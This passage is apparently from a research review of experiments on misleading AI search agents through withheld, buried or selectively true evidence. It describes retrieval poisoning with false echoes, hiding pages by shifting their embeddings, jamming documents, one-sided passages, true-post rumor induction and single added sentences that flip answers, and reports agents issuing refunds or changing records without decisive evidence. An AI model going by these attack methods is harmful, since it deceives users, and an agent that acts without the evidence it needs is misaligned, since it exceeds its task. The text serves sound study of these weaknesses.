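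Guessing also raises pass@4. If four attempts were independent, a model that guessed correctly 7.3% of the time would reach a pass@4 of 26%, and one that guessed correctly 1.6% of the time would reach about 6%. Real attempts partly repeat one another, so the single-attempt rates are probably higher than these. Still, the models may have had far fewer reliable correct answers to lose than the 20-point drop suggests. Pass@4 also counts only correct answers, so an agent that said it could not find out scored the same as one that adopted a falsehood, although those outcomes are very different for a user asking about a medicine.

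Even with all the evidence in place, these agents used it poorly. The researchers counted a supporting document as used if its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within three rounds of retrieval. By that measure, GLM-5.1 used 24.7% of its supporting retrievals, and DeepSeek v3.2, the best of the four models reported, used 32.2%. The measure misses evidence that an agent came back to later. Still, these agents might answer wrongly even with nothing deleted, so a wrong answer after a deletion is not always caused by it.

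The researchers also ran roughly the opposite experiment, in which the evidence was available but the models' memory was of little use. They built a benchmark of 335 questions that depend on little-known facts from the 90 days before it was built, and every model they tested scored below 2% on it closed-book. With live web search, eleven models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% correct per attempt, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. People solved about 30% of the questions in each set, so the newer questions do not seem harder to research. Agents apparently succeed at searching partly because they already know what to look for.

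### Losing a right answer, or keeping a wrong one

The *LiveBrowseComp* models seem to have given fewer right answers because their search was blocked, whereas Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 still gave many right answers after their sources were gone. The two experiments differ too much to show that newer models have learned when to trust their memory.

The two tests had no models in common. Natural Questions and HotpotQA have been public for years and draw their answers from Wikipedia, so a recent model has probably seen the relevant facts many times. BrowseComp questions combine obscure clues, and a closed-book answer may be little more than a guess that fits most of them. A model can reasonably keep a familiar fact when a search fails but drop a tentative guess. The Wikipedia agents could also search at most eight times, while the BrowseComp agents had up to 250 steps in which to abandon an answer.

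Chandradevan and colleagues report no closed-book scores, so we can't tell how many right answers Sonnet and Opus would have given without a search tool. These models may also have lost some right answers. Newer Claude models may respond less to the notice. On HotpotQA, abstention rose from 9% to 21% after the notice for the older Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 4% for Sonnet 5.5. On Natural Questions, both versions almost always ignored the notice.

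Neither habit protects a model from every kind of withholding. If a model abandons its answer whenever a search finds no support, someone can make a well-informed model wrong, or at least silent, by removing the documents that support its answer. If it relies on its memory instead, removing those documents won't work, but someone can preserve an outdated belief, such as the one about Ostrivane, by withholding the update.

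### Acting without the decisive record

An agent with tools may act on a mistake before anyone has the chance to doubt it, as a user could with a wrong answer. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 656 invented tasks in areas such as healthcare, finance and customer service, where agents issue refunds, send documents or change records. A program checks whether the agent obtained the necessary evidence before it acted.

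The researchers tested withholding on 43 tasks that each called for a single action. They made one decisive record unavailable and left the instructions and tools unchanged. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, each in agent software associated with its own model family. With the record available, the agents acted in 84–98% of comparison runs. Without it, DeepSeek and Qwen each acted in 23 of 43 runs and GLM in 20, or about half the time.

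All three agents called the affected tool more often when the record was missing, with DeepSeek's average rising from 1.1 calls to 2.6. Of the 66 runs in which an agent acted despite the missing record, 65 included a call to the tool that should have supplied it. This suggests that the agents saw the record was missing and acted anyway, but they could have asked the tool for something else or called it only after acting.

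Part of the result is probably due to agents acting too early, since removing a record makes no difference to an agent that would have acted before reading it. On the benchmark's main set of single-action tasks, when no evidence was missing, DeepSeek and Qwen acted before completing the required investigation in a little under 40% of the runs in which they acted, and GLM did so in 67%.

Lin and colleagues also tried to change what the agents did about the missing record:

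| What the researchers added | DeepSeek acted (of 43) | GLM acted (of 43) | Qwen acted (of 43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| A warning that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| The relevant tool responses, gathered and shown to the agent | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| A requester's claim that the missing record had been checked and was satisfactory | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The general warning had no clear effect, and the gathered responses had a statistically clear effect only for Qwen. The false reassurance, however, made all three agents much more cautious. The researchers conclude that agents respond more to a claim that conflicts with the records than to a missing record alone. The claim may instead have drawn attention to the missing record, much as the search tool's notice drew attention to a failed search. If so, a manipulator would do better not to mention the record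 than to vouch for it.

Agents did much better when the researchers asked them directly whether an action should go ahead. In a separate test of 99 scenarios, they could allow a proposed action, block it, or defer it. In one third of the scenarios, a decisive record was missing and deferring was correct. When the agents retrieved the evidence themselves, DeepSeek chose correctly in 85% of the comparable scenarios and GLM in 82%, again in their own families' software. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were not in the 43-task withholding test, reached 95% and 94%. Always giving the same answer would have scored 33%. These figures combine three kinds of scenario, so they don't show exactly how often an agent recognized a missing record. But they suggest that some agents that act without the evidence could have noticed it was missing if their task had included deciding whether they knew enough.

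### Text that disappears before the model reads it

A model may also not receive evidence that the user can see in a document she has open. Assistants usually read a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file through an extractor, a program that converts it to plain text. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) tested ten widely used extractors and found 12 kinds of visible content that at least one of them dropped. Eight of the 12 were in Word documents, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes.

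Correcting evidence can be deleted without anyone intending it. In a sample of 1,000 real Word documents, 56% had text in a footer and 13% had footnotes. Most footers probably contain nothing important, but authors also use footnotes and footers for limits, exceptions and disclaimers. If the Ostrivane warning were a footnote in a prescribing guide, a doctor could read it on the page while her assistant received the guide without it.

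Li tested whether an attacker could exploit this gap, using an equipment manual that gave the maximum safe pressure, 80 psi, in its footer. The attacker controls only the file, which contains no false statement and no instruction to the model. Li submitted the file ten times to each of eight systems in October 2026. Gemini and three coding agents (GitHub Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Antigravity) never conveyed the limit. Claude's chat assistant failed to convey it six times, while ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude Code conveyed it every time.

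The results for the chat assistants are a little ambiguous, because Li asked them only to summarize the file, and a summary can leave out a limit that the model read. Li removed this ambiguity in a second experiment by giving GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 the extracted text directly and asking for the maximum pressure. When the footer was missing, all three models replied in effect "Not stated" in all ten trials. When the limit was in the text, they replied "80 psi" every time. The fault therefore lay in the text the models received, not in their reasoning.

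Opus 5.5 almost never abstained in the Wikipedia experiment, but here it abstained every time. The obvious difference is that this question was about one particular manual, so the model had no answer to recall. Its low abstention rate may therefore apply mostly to questions for which it can recall a possible answer.

"Not stated" is the right answer based on the extracted text, and much safer than an invented number, but it is wrong about the manual itself. A user who believes the model has read the whole document may conclude that the manufacturer sets no limit, whereas "I don't know" would probably have sent her back to the page. A summary gives her even less reason to check, because every sentence in it can be true.

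Some systems avoided the problem by reading the file in more than one way. Claude Code often unpacked the document and inspected its parts instead of relying on a standard extractor. Li also tested Notion, a document application that lets users choose the model. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used only the extracted text and missed the pressure limit in all ten trials. GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 also had an image of the page examined and never missed the limit.

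## Experiments that leave the evidence in place but bury or outshine it

Someone who cannot delete a correction can still fill the top search results with other material, which makes an agent less likely to find the correction, or offer a ready-made answer, which makes the agent less likely to look for it. Experimenters have tried both on search agents, but mostly with false material, so their results don't separate the effect of crowding out the correction from the effect of the falsehoods themselves.

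### Up to eight copies of one false claim

Yang and colleagues audited several search agents before training their own (the section on remedies covers the training). They took 1,114 questions from the multi-article test sets HotpotQA and MuSiQue, identified the passage that states each answer, and left it in the Wikipedia collection. A language model then wrote a short passage asserting a plausible wrong answer without support, and the researchers added one, three or eight paraphrases of it, which they call echoes. As before, the agents could run at most four searches and see up to three passages per query.

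For comparison, they also added the same echoes with the right answer in place of the wrong one. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did only somewhat better than chance at telling true echoes from false ones, so the wording gave an agent few clues about which were true.

One question was when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. An agent has to find that Flannery worked for William Randolph Hearst, and then that Hearst entered publishing in 1887. The echoes gave the year as 1890. Search-R1, the agent that almost never abstained in the deletion experiments, searched once for Flannery, received three echoes and answered 1890. The article on Hearst was in the collection, but Search-R1 never searched for him.

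Across Search-R1 and three sizes of Qwen2.5, a single false echo overturned 29–48% of the answers that an agent had got right on the clean collection, and eight echoes overturned 58–66%. A larger model was no safer, as Qwen2.5-32B deferred on 63% of these questions and Qwen2.5-7B on 61%. Qwen2.5-7B deferred at nearly the same rate with two other retrievers.

Eight true echoes raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%, and eight false ones lowered it to 5–9%. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question on the clean collection and about 1.9 with either kind of echo. It seems to have stopped at the first passage that stated an answer, whether or not the answer was right.

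The evidence was easy to bury because each search returned only three results. Even if the search tool never repeated a passage, eight echoes could take every place in the first two searches and two of the three in the third. An agent that stopped after two searches might see nothing else. On a page of ten results, the same eight echoes would leave two places for other pages.

The agents also did poorly on the clean collection. Qwen2.5-7B answered only about 18% of the questions correctly there, so its deference rate is based on roughly 200 questions, probably the easier ones. The experiment also never fills the top results with passages that make no claim. Doing so would show how much harm crowding out the evidence does when there is no false answer to copy.

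### How much of the damage comes from lost evidence reach

Yang and colleagues believe that the agents fail mainly at obtaining the evidence, and that they weigh it well once they have it. Their figures for Qwen2.5-7B, on the questions it had answered correctly without echoes, are the basis for this:

| False echoes added | Evidence reach | Deference when the agent had the evidence | Deference when it did not |
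|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% | 39.2% | 52.2% |
| 3 | 26.3% | 31.4% | 67.1% |
| 8 | 20.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% |

Two other versions of the model, trained with different rewards, also lost more than half of their evidence reach when the number of echoes rose from one to eight.

The formula from the theory section, d = (1 − r)δ0 + rδ1, combines these numbers. Evidence reach is r, and the last two columns give δ1 and δ0 in that order. With eight echoes,

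d = 0.799 × 0.697 + 0.201 × 0.308 ≈ 0.62

so the formula gives an overall deference of 62%, close to the 59–61% that Yang and colleagues measured directly. If the agent had kept its one-echo reach of 52.6% and nothing else had changed, the result would be

d = 0.474 × 0.697 + 0.526 × 0.308 ≈ 0.49

or 49%. If it had retrieved the evidence in every run, deference would be 30.8%, half the original figure.

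These are predictions about what would happen if someone restored the evidence, and the selection problem raised in the theory section applies to them. Yang and colleagues did not randomly assign which runs found the evidence. A run may have found it because the model had partly memorized the answer and searched for that answer, in which case the model might have resisted the echoes even without the evidence.

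This selection probably grows stronger with more echoes. Agents found the evidence in about half of the runs with one echo but in only a fifth of the runs with eight, and those may have been the easiest runs. So although deference was fairly steady among runs where agents found the evidence (39% with one echo, 31% with eight), that doesn't prove that they judge eight copies as soundly as one.

The fact that fewer runs reached the evidence doesn't explain the whole increase in deference, because deference also rose among runs that missed the evidence, from 52.2% with one echo to 69.7% with eight. With one echo, a run that missed the evidence may have missed the echo too, whereas a run with eight echoes could hardly avoid them. Repetition may also have made the claim more convincing.

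The size of the unexplained part depends on how it is calculated. The formula gives a deference of 45% for one echo, which leaves an increase of about 17 points to explain. Lowering only the reach to its eight-echo value adds 4 points, while starting from eight echoes and restoring only the reach removes 13. The results differ because having the evidence lowered deference by 13 points with one echo and by 39 with eight. Lost reach could therefore account for between a quarter and three quarters of the increase.

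A better test is to change reach experimentally and see whether deference changes with it. Yang and colleagues partly did this by making agents search at least three times before answering, with a tool that never returned the same passage twice. The reach figures below cover all 1,114 questions, so they are lower than those in the previous table.

| Agent | Evidence reach, 8 echoes | Deference, 1 echo | Deference, 3 echoes | Deference, 8 echoes |
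|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, told to verify | 10.6% | 40.7% | 62.3% | 64.8% |
| The same, with at least three searches | 27.5% | 26.7% | 36.5% | 54.1% |
| Search-R1 | 14.0% | 40.3% | 59.6% | 64.4% |
| The same, with at least three searches | 29.5% | 20.2% | 36.0% | 55.5% |

The extra searches helped a lot against one or three echoes and much less against eight. In the last column, reach more than doubled, but most runs still missed the evidence and deference stayed above 50%. For Qwen2.5-7B, reach rose by 17 points. Since the evidence seemed to make a 39-point difference to deference, that rise should have reduced deference by about 7 points, and the actual fall was 11. This roughly supports the claim that reach is what matters, although Yang and colleagues also note that some of these agents deferred to the eight copies after retrieving the evidence.

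Raising Search-R1's limit from four searches to eight made almost no difference. With eight false echoes, it averaged 2.02 searches instead of 1.94 and still deferred on 66% of questions, which fits the stopping result in the theory section. Early stopping matters less for Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged only about 1.2 searches with the two alternative retrievers even on the clean collection. Most of its lost reach must therefore have come from echoes filling the first page of results.

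### One false summary against two chains of records

The single false document in *DRNOISE* is too little to bury the evidence. Each of the benchmark's 100 tasks comes with about 16 invented records, such as ledgers, rosters and shipment logs. The records form two chains, each leading to the right answer, but no single record states it. The only change in the noisy condition is an added document that looks ordinary and directly states a wrong answer. Agents could take up to 100 steps, and each search returned five documents, so the false one could be at most one of the five.

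One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. To answer from the records, an agent has to match vendor codes to company names, look up when each certificate expires, and compare arrival times with the schedule. The false document is a short trade-magazine review that names the wrong supplier as meeting both conditions.

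The table gives averages over three runs:

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B lost the fewest points only because its accuracy was low to begin with, and its deference rate is based on about 13 tasks per run. The other four models could clearly do the tasks, but one document was enough to make them lose most of their accuracy. MiMo and GPT-5.4 were equally accurate on the clean collection but differed by 16 points in deference, so a test on clean documents would not have shown which was safer.

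The remaining experiments used GPT-5.4, mostly with a single run that the researchers analyzed in detail. In that run, the model answered 81 tasks correctly without the false document and switched to the false answer on 68 of them (84%) when it was added. Ten of the 100 tasks have yes-or-no answers, so any wrong answer to them matches the planted one. Excluding those ten, the model switched on at least 62 of 71 tasks. In a different agent program, MiroFlow, its accuracy fell from 70% to 22%. With a keyword-based retriever, it solved 23 tasks without the false document and got all 23 wrong with it.

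The presentation of the false document had some effect. Deference fell to 54% when the researchers rewrote it as a hedged post on an anonymous forum. When they rewrote it as an official audit report, deference was 83%, about the same as for the trade review.

With the false document present, GPT-5.4 averaged 4.5 searches instead of 7.1 and retrieved a complete chain of records on 16 tasks instead of 45. Search-R1's searches also became shorter. But the false document in *DRNOISE* took up only one place in five, so early stopping seems to have reduced the evidence more than displacement did. In the formula, r can be low because the agent itself decides to stop looking.

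A general instruction to check the answer against the retrieved documents and keep searching lowered deference from 84% to 69%. Two more specific instructions lowered it to about 20%. Both warned the agent about summaries that directly state an answer and told it to follow the underlying records in any conflict. The researchers wrote these two knowing exactly what the false document looked like, which an ordinary developer would not know. A rule to trust records over summaries might also do little against a forged record. The improvement does show that GPT-5.4 could find and use the records in most of these tasks, but usually didn't when a summary had already supplied an answer.

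### Deferring with the refutation in hand

*DRNOISE* attributes the errors to how evidence is used as well as how it is searched for, because GPT-5.4 sometimes gave the false answer after retrieving a refutation. One task asked for a supplier with a current safety certificate and three on-time deliveries in April. By its seventh search, GPT-5.4 had records showing that Palisade Coatings qualified and that Rook Machining had made a delivery at 12:06 that was due at 11:30. It retrieved the record of the late delivery again on its ninth search, but still answered Rook Machining, the supplier named in the false document. Without that document, it had reached the right answer in five searches.

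In another task, the answer had to be a company branch whose battery storage was online in June. GPT-5.4 retrieved a registry entry that listed the Brookmere branch's battery as under maintenance that month, but still answered Brookmere.

If this happened often, it would contradict Yang and colleagues' view that agents weigh evidence well once they have it. But the researchers picked these examples by hand, along with a third in which GPT-5.4 stopped before its records could settle the question. They also report that every noisy run retrieved at least one true record. This is less damning than it sounds, because one record out of 16 may be just a list of vendor codes that doesn't refute anything.

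Retrieving a complete chain is a stricter test, which GPT-5.4 met in only 10 of the 68 tasks on which it switched. It probably retrieved refutations in more tasks than that, because evidence can refute a wrong answer without establishing the right one. On the clean collection, it solved 81 tasks but retrieved only 45 complete chains, so it often solved tasks without one.

Even so, it gave the false answer in at least 10 (63%) of the 16 noisy runs in which it retrieved a complete chain. Qwen2.5-7B, a much older and smaller model, deferred in only 31% of the runs in which it retrieved the correct passage, with eight false echoes in the collection. Sixteen runs are too few for a precise rate, but the gap is wide enough to need an explanation.

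The form of the evidence may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues' correct passage states the answer, so the model only has to notice that one page gives 1887 and others give 1890. In *DRNOISE*, one sentence gives the false answer, but the model has to work out the true answer from many. To test whether this matters, the researchers replaced one of the two chains with a report that states the true answer directly. Deference fell from 84% to 36%, close to Qwen2.5-7B's 31%.

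That result fits the explanation well, but a report that directly answers the question is also likely to match the agent's query better than a shipment log. Some of the improvement may have come from the agent finding the evidence sooner rather than finding it easier to use.

Another test shows that indirect evidence is not a serious obstacle in itself. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the original records at once, so it had nothing to search for, but the records were just as indirect as before. The model solved all 100 tasks without the false document and 91 with it, giving the false answer in 8. Those 91 must include at least 59 of the 68 tasks on which it had switched while searching, so for most of its errors GPT-5.4 passes the test of intact reasoning described in the first section.

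Indirect evidence seems to become a problem when the agent has to collect it piece by piece. Until the last piece arrives, the false summary is the only complete answer the agent has, which gives it a reason to stop searching. By the time it has every record, they are scattered among irrelevant documents over several rounds of results, whereas the full-evidence test supplied them together. The 8% from that test is a proper estimate of δ1, but the 63% comes from runs that happened to find the refutation while searching. A model's δ1 can therefore be low when it is given all the evidence at once and much higher when it has gathered the same evidence itself.

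This accounts for most of the disagreement between the two papers. In both, agents searched less when a false answer was available, and most runs that ended in the false answer lacked the full evidence. Yang and colleagues still go too far in saying that agents weigh evidence well once they have it, since nearly a third of Qwen2.5-7B's answers switched even when the context plainly stated the truth.

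### One false document in a long research project

Agents that write long reports search many times before they conclude anything, which should give a correction more chances to appear. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested this on 100 research tasks with two open-source programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running three models. For each task they wrote documents supporting one false conclusion, and counted a report as misled only if it endorsed that conclusion as its own. With a single one of these documents available, an average of 54.7% of reports were misled, compared with none when the documents were absent.

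Adding more false documents had little further effect, with an average of 61.0% for three and 58.3% for five. Their position in the search results didn't matter much either (66.2% at the top and 64.5% at the bottom). Yang and colleagues found that eight copies did far more damage than one, but their agents saw three results per query. The agents in this experiment saw ten, so five false documents could not have filled the page.

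There was also less published evidence against the false conclusions. One credited a chemistry program with an invented feature for modeling electric fields and claimed that 92% of research groups used it. An expert can establish that the feature does not exist, but people rarely publish pages denying features nobody has heard of. For tasks like this one, the experiment tests poisoning when agents have little correcting evidence to find.

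When Zhu and colleagues placed false documents in the first set of search results, agents adopted the documents' conclusion in 40.5% of their reports. This rose to 85.5% when the documents were in the last set, just before the agents wrote their reports. Agents that saw the documents early may have found reasons to doubt them in later searches, or the documents may have dropped out of their notes. In either case, an agent is most vulnerable to whoever controls its final search, because it can no longer look for a correction.

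Zhu and colleagues also split the adoption rate into two factors, much as the formula for deference does. For WebThinker running the model Intern-S1-Pro, 72% of runs retrieved at least one false document, and 76% of those runs adopted its conclusion, so 55% of all runs adopted it. Across the six combinations of program and model, 72% to 98% of runs retrieved a false document, and 51% to 81% of those runs adopted the conclusion. The models could recognize the documents as false when that was their only task. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search tools all judged it misleading, and those five included the three models that later ran the research programs.

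They also tested a commercial product, Gemini Deep Research, by supplying the documents as local sources and leaving its own web search on. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. Unlike the open-source programs, it became more vulnerable with more documents.

### Hiding a page, and jamming an answer

All of these experiments gave the agent a false answer to adopt. An attacker can also reduce evidence reach without supplying a false answer, by making the correcting page harder to retrieve. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can add a little text to a page, as a Wikipedia contributor or forum commenter can. The attacker does not know what users will ask, which retriever will search the page, or what else is in the collection.

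The attack exploits how many current retrievers work. They use a language model to turn each document and query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and return the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. Texts on the same topic usually have similar embeddings. Li and colleagues confirmed this with 240 generated documents on 24 topics, and designed their added text to move a page's embedding away from its topic. They report that the same addition to a page worked against several retrievers. They also warn that ordinary edits might accidentally have a similar effect.

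A person who opens the page can still read its original text, including the correction. But the agent can't tell a page that has dropped out of the results from a deleted one, so the findings on deleted evidence should apply.

In the Ostrivane case, an outsider could not do this to the medicines regulator's own notice but might do it to a wiki article that repeats the warning. A page's owner has more control, so a manufacturer that must publish a warning on its website could comply by showing it clearly to human readers and still make it hard for an assistant to find.

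*Machine Against the RAG* (2024) describes an earlier attack called jamming, in which an attacker adds a "blocker" document to the collection so that a system stops answering a particular query. The researchers counted a query as jammed if the system answered it before they inserted the document but not afterwards. The systems normally retrieved five documents per query, so a single blocker could leave four genuine ones in the context. A blocker can work by getting the model to refuse while the evidence is still in the context, so unlike eight echoes, it does not need to push the evidence out of the results.

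A jammed system gives no false answer, so jamming does not raise d. The woman asking about Ostrivane would be safer with "I don't know" than with a confident yes, but she still would not learn about her liver. She also could not tell whether the model had been jammed or had searched properly and found nothing.

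## Experiments in which everything the model is shown is true

Most agents in the previous section found a false answer somewhere in their search results, so a good enough fact-checker could in principle have protected them. But a fact-checker has nothing to reject when every statement is true. The reports on Ostrivane, including the normal liver tests after one month, are all accurate, yet an assistant that reads only those may conclude that six months of daily use is safe. The error comes from the missing warning and from using a one-month result to answer a question about six months, and checking each statement separately would reveal neither problem.

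### What a fact-check tests

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, describe this kind of deception with two conditions. The first, local truth, applies to each fragment of evidence e separately:

P(e | G*) = 1

G* is what really happened, including which events caused which, so the condition means that the fragment is certain to hold given the facts. The second, the global lie, applies to the whole set of fragments E:

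P(H_f | E) > P(H_r | E)

H_f is a false account of the events and H_r is the true one. The condition holds when a reader who has seen the whole set considers the false account more probable.

A fact-checker tests only the first condition. Testing the second requires already knowing the true account, or at least having the evidence that someone left out.

The second condition concerns what the reader ends up believing, and it can be met even when the reader reasons well. In the ten-test example from the theory section, even the informed reader reaches 62% confidence in the claim. If the claim is false, three genuine results therefore satisfy both conditions even though the reader made no mistake. So a high success rate against a model is not enough to show that the model reasoned badly.

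Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, ran an automated fact-checker on one-sided passages written by a language model, which was told to argue for or against a position on an open question while staying factually correct. The fact-checker could not judge about 70% of the sentences, both in these passages and in the ordinary ones used for comparison. Of the sentences it could judge, it rated 73–79% as supported in the one-sided passages and 63% in the ordinary ones. A filter based on these verdicts would therefore tend to remove ordinary passages before one-sided ones.

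In the same figures, the tool rated more than a fifth of the checkable sentences in the one-sided passages as contradicted. Wu and Saxena attribute such verdicts partly to sentences that lose their meaning out of context and partly to the tool's errors. That is plausible, but it leaves some doubt about whether every passage was true.

### Filling the results with one side of a question

Wu and Saxena added their passages to a collection of 4,662 Wikipedia pages covering 452 open questions. The attacker could add passages but not alter the existing pages, the retriever or the model. The system retrieved five passages per question, and one added passage took about one of the five places. Five added passages took 92–93% of the places, and the share going to relevant genuine pages fell from 64% to 6–7%, so genuine pages can be crowded out without false material.

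These questions have no single right answer, so Wu and Saxena measured how far the answers leaned to one side. They converted texts to embeddings, found the direction along which passages with different viewpoints varied most, and scored each text by where it fell along that direction. The scores agreed closely with GPT-5.2's ratings of how strongly passages supported or opposed a position.

One added passage shifted the scores of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers by 67% or 92% of their usual size, depending on which side the attacker favored. Five passages shifted them by 125% or 203%. Ten did little more than five, because five had already filled nearly all the places. A single passage shifted GPT-4.1's scores less, by 36–40%, but five shifted them almost as much as the DeepSeek model's. These shifts occurred even though the prompt told the models to think critically.

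Retrievers that penalize near-duplicates limited the added passages to 20% to 30% of the results. But even without an attack, only about 35% of their results were relevant genuine pages, compared with 64% for the plain retriever.

### True posts that suggest a false rumor

Hu and colleagues tested conclusions that could be wrong, whereas an answer that leans too far to one side is hard to call wrong. They used tweets from PHEME, a public collection of tweets about breaking news, covering six events, including the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. They drew the evidence from tweets that annotators had marked as true or as not being rumors. They drew the conclusions to induce from rumors marked false or unverified, though an unverified rumor may be true.

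A team of language-model agents drafted a narrative from the pool, cut it into posts and put them in order. Accounts the team controlled then published the posts. The model under test, acting as a neutral analyst, read the feed and wrote its own conclusion before it had to say whether it believed the rumor.

One false rumor was that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was the first person killed in the *Charlie Hebdo* attack. The attackers had already killed journalists inside the building. The posts said that he was patrolling nearby and was the first to confront the attackers. The analyst concluded with 92% confidence that he was the first victim, though no post had said so and others could have been killed before he confronted the attackers.

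The attack was tested on 14 models, none of which is a leading model today. On average, it succeeded 74.4% of the time against proprietary models and 70.6% against open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Success rates for individual models ranged from 42% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 92% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku.

In the closest comparisons, models trained to reason at length were more susceptible. At seven billion parameters, a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 accepted 79% of the rumors and an ordinary Qwen2.5 model accepted 67%. At 14 billion, the figures were 77% and 72%. Asking two models to reason step by step also raised their acceptance rates on one event by three to five percentage points. Hu and colleagues think a model practiced at building causal chains will also build them between unrelated facts. This is plausible, but the paired models also differed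 in other parts of their training. Among the three GPT-4.1 models, the most capable was the least susceptible, accepting 66% of the rumors, while the smallest accepted 86%.

Consulting more models gave little protection. Hu and colleagues took a majority vote of five analysts, or gave the analysts' reports and the original feed to another model that acted as judge. The vote and the judge accepted the false conclusion in over 60% of cases. The judge could read every post, but the attackers had chosen them, so it had no independent source that could contradict the posts.

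### Whether selection or ordering did the work

Hu and colleagues report no condition in which the analyst read a random sample of true posts, or no posts at all. We therefore don't know how often the models would have accepted these rumors anyway. Some of the rumors spread widely at the time, so the models may have learned them in training.

In a test on the *Charlie Hebdo* event, the full team of agents succeeded 77.0% of the time, while a single agent doing the whole job succeeded 26.8% of the time. Unless the single agent's posts made the rumors less believable, the analyst would have accepted at most about a quarter of the rumors without the team's work. This suggests that the choice and presentation of the posts mattered a great deal.

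However, the experiment doesn't separate the effects of selection and ordering. Removing the agent that edits the account lowered the attack's success rate from 77.0% to 69.7%. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to the loss of ordering, but the agent also cuts the account into separate posts, so the 7.3-point drop combines both effects. Showing the same posts in a shuffled order would isolate the effect of order. Since the attack still succeeded 69.7% of the time without the editor, selection and wording probably contributed more than ordering.

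Some of the posts may also have stated the rumor itself. The account built to support the claim that there were 13 hostages in a Sydney café includes the fragment "13 individuals counted", and the one for the claim that the gunman in Ottawa was a convert to Islam mentions reports of a conversion. If these claims are false, the fragments are either false themselves or accurate reports of someone else's mistake. Either way, the analyst does not have to connect separate facts to reach the conclusion. A language model on the attacking team was responsible for rejecting false fragments and may have let some through, so some of the measured success may be due to poisoning.

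### One sentence added to complete evidence

Four of the same five researchers then tried an attack that adds one sentence and removes nothing. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models either a complete medical abstract with a research question or a complete piece of code to check for security flaws. The attacker, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote the added sentence. It had access to the right answer, and the original evidence had to support what it wrote.

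The sentence targets what philosophers call a warrant, an unstated step between the evidence and the conclusion. If an abstract reports that patients on a drug improved, the warrant is the assumption that the drug caused the improvement. A true remark that the study was small weakens that assumption without denying that the patients improved. A reader who had already weighed the whole abstract would learn nothing from the remark, and so would have no reason to change their answer.

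In one case, the code had a flaw that let an attacker insert malicious content into a web page. Luna, which was also one of the models under test, identified the code as vulnerable with 93% confidence. The added note correctly stated that a certain write to memory stayed within its limits, which had nothing to do with the flaw. After seeing the note, Luna judged the code safe with 98% confidence.

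In the theory section's formula, r stays at 1, because the model always has the refutation, and the added sentence raises δ1.

The headline success rates are 54.9% for proprietary models and 80.0% for open-weight ones. These are best-of-ten figures, meaning that the attacker tried up to ten sentences separately and succeeded if any one of them changed a right answer to a wrong one. The first sentence alone did much less:

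| Models and task | First sentence | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary, medicine | 18.6% | 57.8% |
| Proprietary, code | 24.1% | 51.9% |
| Open-weight, medicine | 25.8% | 66.8% |
| Open-weight, code | 60.4% | 93.1% |

When the attacker had to choose one sentence without seeing how the model responded to any of the options, it changed 27% of GPT-5.6 Terra's right answers in medicine and 21% in code. These figures are more realistic for an attacker who cannot see the assistant's answers.

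Making ten attempts also makes it more likely that an answer will change by chance. If a model changed its answer at random 10% of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts would differ in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of cases. The code results need particular care because half of the samples were vulnerable, so guessing would score 50%, and the open-weight models scored only 50–60% before the attack. Their correct answers may have been little more than guesses.

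A comparison with other added sentences shows how much the targeting contributed. Luna was both attacker and target, with three attempts on each of 100 cases per task:

| Sentence added | Medicine: answers changed | Code: answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Weakens the step that matters most | 55% | 37% |
| Weakens a less important step | 27% | 21% |
| Neutrally restates a detail | 11% | 28% |

In medicine, the targeted sentence clearly had a larger effect than repeating a fact. In code, its effect was nine points larger than the neutral restatement's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More than a quarter of the right answers changed when a true detail was merely repeated, either because the repetition drew attention to the wrong part of the code or because the answers were unstable to begin with. Running the model again with nothing added would help distinguish these explanations.

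The medical answers could be yes, no or maybe, and changing a yes to a maybe counted as a success, the same as changing it to a no. A needless "maybe" is usually less dangerous for a patient than a wrong "no".

In separate calls, Luna also judged whether the sentences were true to the source. It accepted 88% of the successful medical sentences and 96% of those about code, though an independent judge might have been stricter. When asked to find a sentence that didn't fit, Luna picked the added one less than 10% of the time, even though it flagged a sentence in a quarter of the medical abstracts with nothing added.

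Discussion didn't help either. Hu and colleagues had teams of three models debate cases in which the added sentence had already misled Luna. The team's first vote was right in 232 of these cases and wrong in another 232. After the debate, 55 of the right votes had become wrong, and only 11 of the wrong votes had become right. All three models had read the same sentence, and none could look anything up.

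### A true answer to a different question

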